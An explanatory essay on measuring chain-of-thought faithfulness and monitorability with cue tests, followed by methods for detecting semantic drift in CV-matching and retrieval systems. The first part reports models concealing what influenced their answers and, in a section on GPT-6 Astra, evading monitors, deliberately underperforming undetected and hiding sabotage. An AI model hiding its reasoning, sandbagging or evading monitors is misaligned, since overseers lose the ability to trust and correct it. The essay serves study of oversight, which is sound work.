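The usual test adds a *cue* to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. A cue points to one answer without giving a good reason for it.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the cued answer.
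4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The result is

mention rate = switches to the cued answer with the cue acknowledged / all switches to the cued answer

Suppose an employer asks a language model to pick the best of four applicants for each of 200 jobs, then asks again after adding a note that a manager likes one of the three applicants the model didn't pick. The model keeps its choice for 120 jobs, switches to the manager's favourite for 60 and switches to one of the other two applicants for 20. Its reasoning mentions the note in 24 of the 60 cases where it switched to the favourite, so the mention rate is 24/60, or 40%.

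Only the 60 switches count because they are the evidence that the note affected the choice. If the model ignored the note, reasoning that leaves it out is accurate. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their answers in 67–76% of cases and often didn't mention the cue in those cases either, which it treats as hidden unfaithfulness. That is possible, since a cue can affect the reasoning without changing the final choice, but an unchanged answer can't show whether it did.

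The mention rate also doesn't show how often the model follows a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore mostly uses the share of all cued responses that follow the cue without recording the decision to do so. In the hiring example, this share is 36 of 200, or 18%. A model that followed the note only five times and never mentioned it would have a lower mention rate (0%), but this share would be only 2.5%.

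### Answers that change by chance

Models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 hard science questions with no cue (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second prompt had contained the right answer as a cue, a tester could have mistaken those 16 changes for hidden influence.

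Chance switches usually lower the mention rate, because the model's reasoning is unlikely to mention a cue that had no effect. In the hiring example, the model switched 20 times to the two applicants the manager didn't favour, which suggests about 10 chance switches per applicant. Removing 10 from the 60 switches to the manager's favourite gives a rate of 24/50, or 48%. The AI company Anthropic has used a correction that also assumes chance switches are spread equally over the options. METR objects that a model may have ruled some options out and be guessing among the rest. If the manager's favourite was often the model's close second choice, 20 of the 60 switches might have happened without the cue, and the rate would be 24/40, or 60%.

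Repeating the question without the cue is safer than relying on such a correction. METR kept only problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts without the cue, and asked for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer, so that lucky guesses were very unlikely.

### Studies from 2023 to 2025

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

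Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it has written. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, replaced it with dots or reworded it. The model's answers with and without reasoning differed more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement in accuracy over having no reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more text to process. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

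Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young ran a similar test in March 2026 on twelve reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without cues that pointed to a wrong answer. Five written cues made the models switch answers 10,276 times, about once in every three runs with those cues. A sixth cue, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely made them switch.

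Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Cue | Switches | Mention rate, Claude | Mention rate, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
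| The question's metadata lists it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgments, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted the rate poorly. Some rankings change considerably with the method. The professor cue has the second-lowest rate under one method and the highest under the other, and Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh among the models to first. The likely reason is that the phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The figures therefore don't support Young's conclusions that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking and that the relative rankings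 hold under both methods.

The wording of the cues may matter as much as the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model could explain the difference. Each question also had only one run without a cue, so some of the switches may be due to chance.

A rougher keyword count compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. Cue-related words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but much of the gap could exist simply because final answers are often short. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

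A change that makes a model mention cues more often may not be an improvement, because it could also make the model follow them more often. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) checked for this after steering models' activations. In Gemma-3 12B, the only model whose acknowledgement rate changed substantially, the rate rose from 47% to 54%, while use of the cue stayed almost the same (71% and 70%).

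### What an omission shows

*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that chains of thought often misrepresent how a model reached its conclusion, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The cue test supports the first claim. If the manager's note changed the choice but the explanation discusses only the applicant's skills, a reader will misunderstand what decided it.

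Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since a short text can't describe everything that happens in a network. In some models, more than half of the passages that failed the cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. One of those tests replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

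That test, though, measures whether the choice depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning names everything that influenced the choice. The manager's note might lead the model to look for merits in the favourite and then choose based on them. Deleting that reasoning would change the choice, but an employer reading it to check for favouritism would find no mention of the note. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes omissions similarly, with hidden information nudging the steps of an argument that still looks plausible.

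Another reply is that the usual cues are too easy. A model can copy an answer from a note without written reasoning, but it may have to work through a complicated cue in writing. To test this, METR wrote 131 cues, some containing calculations or puzzles, and measured how well each model could solve them without reasoning. In 21,272 runs with cues that the models couldn't use without reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the cue.

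This standard is more lenient than the usual one because reasoning passes if it shows every major step, even if it gives a false source for the idea, such as a dream. When METR required the models to acknowledge the cue, they weren't reliably faithful even with complex cues. METR also had to tell the models forcefully to use the cues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That instruction may have made the models mention the cues more often.

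In a 2026 replication of related work, Dhoot tested 11 models on 60 questions that each model could usually answer. Cues that stated an answer increased the share of responses that followed the cue without mentioning it, by between 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b (about two questions, which could be chance) and 38 points for GPT-5.5. With cues that needed a calculation, the largest increase was 5 points.

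Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the judge looked for an acknowledgement of simple cues, but for complex cues it looked only for the calculation. The models also followed complex cues less often, and Dhoot notes that the experiment doesn't show whether they were unable or unwilling to use them.

Another experiment suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Dhoot used several kinds of encoded cue and measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode them. Most models needed it to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. Even when models could decode a cue silently, they usually wrote out the steps, and no combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%. Because they didn't need to write these steps, they might stop if developers trained them to evade monitoring.

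The evidence suggests that a model's stated reasoning is informative about long, difficult tasks, but not about simple influences. For example, METR says that a model reviewing a CV may take a protected characteristic into account without this being detectable in its reasoning. Swapping the names on CVs is therefore a much better test of a CV screener than asking it for reasons.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

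Someone supervising a model may not need a complete account of its reasoning, as long as the written reasoning reveals a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a test. *Monitorability* is how well a person or another model can tell from the written reasoning whether that behaviour occurred. If a cue led the model to its answer and the written reasoning attributes the answer to a dream, that reasoning is unfaithful, but it would make an attentive reader suspicious.

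The two properties need different measurements. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by showing another model the answer and reasoning for one input and asking it to predict the answer to a similar input. For monitorability, it uses a score called g-mean², which is normally

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Here, sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of 0, so it scores 0.

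METR had OpenAI's o3 model read the solver's reasoning without seeing the prompt and decide whether the solver had used a cue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases with a cue and 96.2% of those without one, which gives a g-mean² of 0.96. It still identified 99% of the cases with cues that needed no reasoning, even though the models often failed to acknowledge those cues.

At these rates, most of the monitor's flags would be wrong if the behaviour were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a cue, the monitor would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. METR acknowledges that the runs with and without cues used different problems and prompts, so the monitor could have relied on some other difference between the two groups, as the Alzheimer's detector may have relied on recording conditions.

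*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a monitor needs a baseline. The paper's monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's hint had changed from answers that it hadn't. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning helped the monitor.

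A monitor can also fail even when it has all the relevant information. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security, and a reference answer. The models rated the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and their majority verdict matched the human rating 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common rating would have matched it 53% of the time. A low monitorability score can therefore reflect a weak monitor, and doesn't by itself show that the reasoning is unfaithful.

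### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

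OpenAI adds that its findings about evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The decrease in monitorability still matters, because a model can misbehave less often and be harder to catch when it does. Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

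OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the results with simple and complex cues. But a more capable model can do more without writing out its reasoning, so the range of such tasks may grow. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

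## Detecting semantic drift in deployed matching systems

A matcher that passes every test before launch can still go wrong later, because applicants, documents, software and users' expectations change. The system keeps producing scores, and a score of 80 looks the same whether or not it still means a good match. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a "silent degradation" of retrieval quality as language and facts change.

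### Four sources of drift

Semantic drift, a mismatch between a score and its intended meaning, has four main sources. Each calls for a different signal.

| Source | Example in the CV matcher | Signal that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The score never measured the intended match | The rule is "B only", so it has rewarded the job title since the first day | Counterfactual pairs, or labelled CVs with the title but not the experience |
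| Queries or documents change | Applicants without the experience start adding the job title | Tests comparing old and new data show a change, and labels on recent CVs show whether it matters |
| The encoder or preprocessing changes | A new PDF reader loses the line with the job title | The same raw CVs, scored before and after |
| Users change what they count as a match | Managers start to accept experience from a related trade | New human labels for old pairs |

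The retrievers that preferred short documents had the first problem before deployment, and so did PubMedCLIP, whose similarity scores came from printed markings.

The remedies differ too. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that retraining may be unavoidable when the relationship between inputs and right answers changes, but that it does not fix a defective sensor. Retraining would also be the wrong response to a PDF reader that loses lines.

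### Rerunning a labelled set of queries

The most direct check uses a fixed set of queries for which people have labelled the relevant documents.

1. Collect a few hundred real queries and a copy of the documents to search. Add cases that break the usual patterns, such as CVs with the job title but not the experience.
2. Have people label the documents using written criteria, without seeing the system's scores.
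3. Store everything in its raw form, before any preprocessing.
4. Rerun the system on a schedule and after every software change, and compare the results query by query.

A fall in accuracy on a fixed set of queries, documents and labels points to the encoder or preprocessing, because only the system can have changed. To look for changes in the inputs, the tester labels recent queries and documents. To find out whether users' standards have changed, the tester has people relabel some old pairs without seeing the old labels.

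Suppose a system is tested on the same 200 queries each month, and it puts a relevant document in its top ten for 160 of them in January and 148 in February. It failed on 20 queries where it had succeeded before, and succeeded on 8 where it had failed. McNemar's test, which the name-swapping audits used, gives (|20 − 8| − 1)² / 28 = 4.3, which is significant at the 5% level.

Labels go out of date when documents move or disappear. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Still Fresh?*, using 203 questions about LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, from FreshStack, a benchmark of technical questions. They searched ten code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, LangChain's repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. But the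 2025 collection still supported all but one of the 640 facts needed to answer the questions, partly because related repositories now covered the same material.

A language model judged the documents in both collections, and the researchers used its labels to rank fourteen retrievers each time. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

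Fourteen retrievers form 91 pairs.

| Measure | τ | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@50 | 0.978 | 1 |
| α-nDCG@10, which gives less credit for repeated facts | 0.846 | 7 |
| Coverage@20, the share of needed facts found in the top 20 | 0.692 | about 14 |

The rankings of the fourteen retrievers were stable, especially for Recall@50, which is reassuring for someone choosing between them. But twelve scored lower on α-nDCG@10 in 2025, although the retrievers themselves had not changed. BM25, for example, fell from 0.228 to 0.187. A company monitoring only its own retriever could mistake such a fall for a fault in the model. Running an unchanged reference system such as BM25 alongside it would help, because a similar fall in both suggests that the collection has become harder to search.

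The stability also depended on new relevance labels, because many documents labeled in 2024 no longer existed. The same language model labeled both collections, so any consistent error in its labels would affect both rankings and could make them look more alike.

### A defect detector and a new way of resizing images

Small changes in preprocessing can severely degrade a model that relies on the wrong feature. Kauffmann and colleagues showed this with D2Neighbors, a simple detector of manufacturing defects. It compares a product photograph with photographs of good products, adds up the squared differences between pixels, and flags the product if even the closest matches differ greatly from it.

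The researchers changed only how the software shrank the photographs. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. The new one included antialiasing, which smooths out fine detail that the smaller image can't represent. Although the new images were better quality, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

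As attribution maps had already suggested, part of the anomaly score came from high frequencies (rapid changes between neighbouring pixels) in irrelevant parts of the background. Antialiasing removed much of this detail, so all the scores fell. Suppose the cut-off is 10, and a defective bottle gets 6 points from the defect and 5 from background detail. It scores 11, and the detector flags it. If antialiasing reduces the background's contribution to 1, the same bottle scores 7 and passes.

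A comparison of distance measures supports this explanation. The detector deteriorated more when it summed absolute differences, which gives many small background differences more influence than squaring does. It was more robust when it raised the differences to the fourth power, which gives small ones less influence. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, also got noticeably worse after the change.

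The detector had relied on background detail all along, and the new resizing method exposed that reliance. Rerunning the detector on a labelled set of raw photographs would have revealed the damage, but using photographs saved after resizing would not, because they would never pass through the new software.

### Overlap between two versions' results

When developers replace an encoder, they can compare which documents the old and new versions retrieve. For each query, they find the ten nearest documents under each version, searching the same collection, and count how many documents appear in both sets of results. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because the same position in the old and new embeddings may represent different things.

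| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
| New version | b | a | d | k | c | g | l | e | m | i |

Seven documents (a, b, c, d, e, g and i) are in both lists, so the overlap is 7/10, or 0.7. Dividing by the 13 different documents in the two lists instead gives 0.54, so a report should state which formula it uses. The tester then averages the overlap over many queries and closely examines the queries with the lowest overlap.

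Measuring overlap requires no labels, but low overlap doesn't show that the new version is worse. If f, h and j were irrelevant and k, l and m are relevant, the change is an improvement. When many documents have nearly equal scores, a trivial change can also reorder them. People can find out which version is better for this query by labelling only the six documents that differ.

High overlap can also be misleading, because both versions may retrieve the same ten documents by relying on the same irrelevant feature. Overlap also doesn't measure changes in the scores, which matter if a recruiter contacts every candidate above a cut-off.

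### Two-sample tests on embeddings

If the encoder hasn't changed, a tester can embed a sample of old texts and a sample of new ones and test whether both could have come from the same distribution. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, mention the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for single numbers and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for longer lists such as embeddings. With old embeddings x and x′, new embeddings y and y′, and a similarity function k that is higher for closer embeddings,

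MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If nothing has changed, embeddings are about as similar across the two samples as within them, and the result is close to 0. To judge whether a result is unusually large, the tester mixes the samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates the result for each split. If the original result is higher than 95% of the recalculated ones, it triggers an alarm.

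Gupta and colleagues propose a simpler method for text. It divides the old embeddings into clusters, assigns each new embedding to the nearest cluster, and compares the shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are a cluster's old and new shares, and m is their average. If three clusters held 50%, 30% and 20% of last year's CVs and hold 30%, 30% and 40% of this year's, the divergence is 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1.

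In the paper's experiments, using more clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gains became small somewhere between six and ten clusters. The choice of embedding also mattered, and Word2Vec, an older embedding, did consistently poorly. Four of the paper's five authors worked for Fiddler AI, whose monitoring product uses the method. The experiments measured how strongly the method responded to changes in the data, such as a different mix of topics, but a strong response doesn't mean that a model's accuracy has fallen.

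That gap causes many false alarms. If a hospital starts a recruitment drive for nurses, the CVs will change, but the matcher may still handle nurses well. As with paired tests, large samples can make negligible differences statistically significant. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every week on independent samples, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

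These tests can also miss changes that the encoder barely represents. For example, the embedding models that hardly distinguished a claim from its opposite would be poor at detecting that many documents now say the opposite of what they used to.

### Explanation shift

A change in the inputs matters more if it affects a feature that the model uses. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, therefore compare attributions instead of inputs:

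1. Compute Shapley values for data like the training data that the model hasn't seen.
2. Compute them for the new data.
3. Mark each old list of scores 0 and each new list 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC on lists held back from its training.

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random new case than to a random old one, with ties counting as half. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish new cases from old ones. A clearly higher AUC triggers an alarm, and the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions changed.

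Suppose half of last year's applicants had both experience and the job title, and half had neither. This year, half still have experience, but 80% include the title. Under "B only", the title's Shapley value, measured against last year's applicants, is +0.5 when the title is present and −0.5 when it is absent. A random new CV has a higher value than a random old one with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the two are equal with probability 0.5. The AUC for telling new CVs from old ones by this value is therefore 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. Under "A only", the title's value is always 0 and the distribution of values for experience hasn't changed, so the AUC is 0.5. A test on the CVs themselves would raise an alarm in both cases.

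Mougan and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data with 50,000 cases in each sample.

- They raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each feature found nothing (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.
- They shifted a feature that had no effect on the right answer. The input test detected the shift, while the attributions and predictions showed no significant change.
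- They trained a model on the sum of two features, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, then swapped the ranges. The attributions changed, but the distribution of predictions did not.

The experiment with correlated features favours attributions because it tests the inputs only one at a time. A test on both features together can find the change, as the paper acknowledges in its comparison of methods. The experiment with the unused feature is better evidence for the method. With the swapped ranges, a model that had learned the sum exactly would still be right every time, so the alarm would not reflect any loss of accuracy.

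They also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether someone's commute took more than 20 minutes. On 2018 data, the detector's AUC was closest to its baseline for California and highest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This ordering is plausible, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost in each place.

Mougan and colleagues state that without labels their method can't predict a loss of accuracy or detect a change in which answers are right. They also leave open whether it works for text and images, so its value for dense retrievers is unproven. Decker and colleagues write that it is unclear when a change in attributions signals a real fall in performance, and that attributions can be unreliable on shifted data. Their alternative matches each new input with a similar old one and restores the old values feature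 by feature to estimate which changes increased the model's error. This method still needs assumptions, because nobody can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of change.

The type of attribution also affects what sets off the detector. For linear models, Mougan and colleagues use conditional Shapley values, which take correlations between features into account. As the "B only" example showed, these values can credit a feature that the model ignores, so a change in that feature could set off the detector. Their unused-feature experiment didn't test this because its features were independent.

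*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses the same classifier to test whether a model's attributions differ between social groups instead of between dates. This test could supplement the name-swapping tests of CV screeners.

### Unchanged scores that are still wrong

The table applies these signals to the CV matcher. It again starts with last year's applicants, half of whom have both features and half neither.

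| Rule | What changed | Test on inputs | AUC on attributions | Accuracy on recent CVs | Faulty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | Nothing | No alarm | 0.5 | 100% | Yes |
| B only | 80% now have the title, 50% the experience | Alarm | 0.65 | 70% | Yes |
| A only | 80% now have the title, 50% the experience | Alarm | 0.5 | 100% | No |
| A only | 80% now have both | Alarm | 0.65 | 100% | No |

In the last row, the company has simply attracted more qualified applicants, but both detectors raise an alarm.

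The first row is more worrying because tests on embeddings and attributions compare the present with the past, so they won't detect the fault if the matcher already rewarded the title in the past and still does. Neighbour overlap has the same limitation, because replacing one "B only" encoder with another would give perfect overlap. Labels on recent CVs reveal the fault only if some of those CVs have the title without the experience or the experience without the title.

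### Language models as outside judges

Labelling new matches every month is expensive, so some teams ask a language model to rate them. In *Semantic Candidate–Job Matching* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues did this at the staffing company ManpowerGroup after fine-tuning an encoder on past pairs of jobs and CVs. They gave GPT-4.1 one job and one candidate at a time, with no indication of which encoder had retrieved the candidate, and had it rate the fit from 0 to 100.

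| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean match score from the system | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Candidates with a match score of at least 60 | 6.2% | 95.0% |
| Candidates whom GPT-4.1 rated above 60 | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Candidates whom GPT-4.1 rated above 80 | 43.8% | 45.6% |

The system's own scores rose sharply after training, but GPT-4.1's ratings hardly changed. The scores rose because training had increased the similarity of matching pairs, so a score of 60 no longer meant the same thing, even though the candidates were not much better. A company that kept its old cut-off would have gone from rejecting almost everyone to accepting almost everyone.

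The ratings are useful only if they reflect what recruiters want, and the paper reports no comparison with recruiters' own ratings. GPT-4.1's instructions were to give weight to transferable skills and not to penalise a few missing requirements too heavily, so the 88% may be too high. Hiring outcomes are a poor substitute for recruiters' ratings. In the training data, they also depended on clients' preferences and whether candidates turned up. Their correlation with the fine-tuned encoder's scores was only 0.07 to 0.21 across the reported checks.

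To validate a judge, people label a sample of the same pairs and the tester measures agreement. *Policy-Grounded Dynamic Facet Suggestions for Job Search* (2026) describes using a language model to label at scale only once its agreement with people is acceptable, according to measures such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

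Raw agreement can look much better than kappa. In *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), two people checked 50 disputed sentences from job adverts. One decided that 44 didn't describe a skill, and the other that 33 didn't. They agreed on 74% of the sentences, but they would be expected to agree on 62% by chance (0.88 × 0.66 + 0.12 × 0.34), so kappa was only 0.31. Testers should measure agreement between people first, since low agreement may mean the criteria are unclear.

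The people must also decide independently. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), a language model's labels matched recruiters' recorded decisions on 924 of 927 values. But the recruiters saw the deployed system's prediction before recording a decision and gave feedback only on selected candidates, so the paper is right not to call this result accuracy.

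One automatic judge's good agreement with human labels is weak evidence that another judge will agree well. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compares human relevance labels with those from many automatic judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, six judges from one team scored from 0.17 to 0.39, and the best judge from another team scored 0.50. A company should therefore validate its own combination of model and prompt, and do so again whenever either changes.

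Language models also tend to be lenient judges. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports that they marked many more documents as relevant than people did, but did so consistently across search systems. Constant leniency does little harm when comparing one month with the next, but it would distort an estimate of how many matches are good. Replacing the judge with a stricter one could also look like drift in the matcher.

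A few human labels can correct much of this. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs as judges. Sixteen labels per topic raised the programs' agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166 and removed most of the bias towards high grades. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labels also helped ordinary language model judges, although those judges still graded too high on one collection.

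Even a validated judge needs regular checks. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside expert labellers since late 2022 and regularly compares the models' labels with those of trained people. The paper also cites evidence that measures based on language models' labels are less sensitive than those based on human labels, so a small decline in quality could go unnoticed.

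If the judge and the matcher share a fault, their agreement on ordinary cases can hide it. The judge in *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) sometimes marked a job advert as asking for communication skills because of a single mention of mentoring. Grok 3 rated a keyword-stuffed CV highly, so it would be useless for detecting a matcher that rewards keywords.

Judges therefore need counterfactual tests of their own. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) provides a suitable design. The researchers took CVs with all the required qualifications and edited the evidence for particular ones, making 15 versions of each CV. They asked 15 experts to confirm that the versions suited the test. Four language models each evaluated every version 20 times, because answers can vary even at temperature 0. If a judge's rating stays the same when a required qualification is removed from the CV, its approval is no evidence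 that the matcher checks for that qualification.
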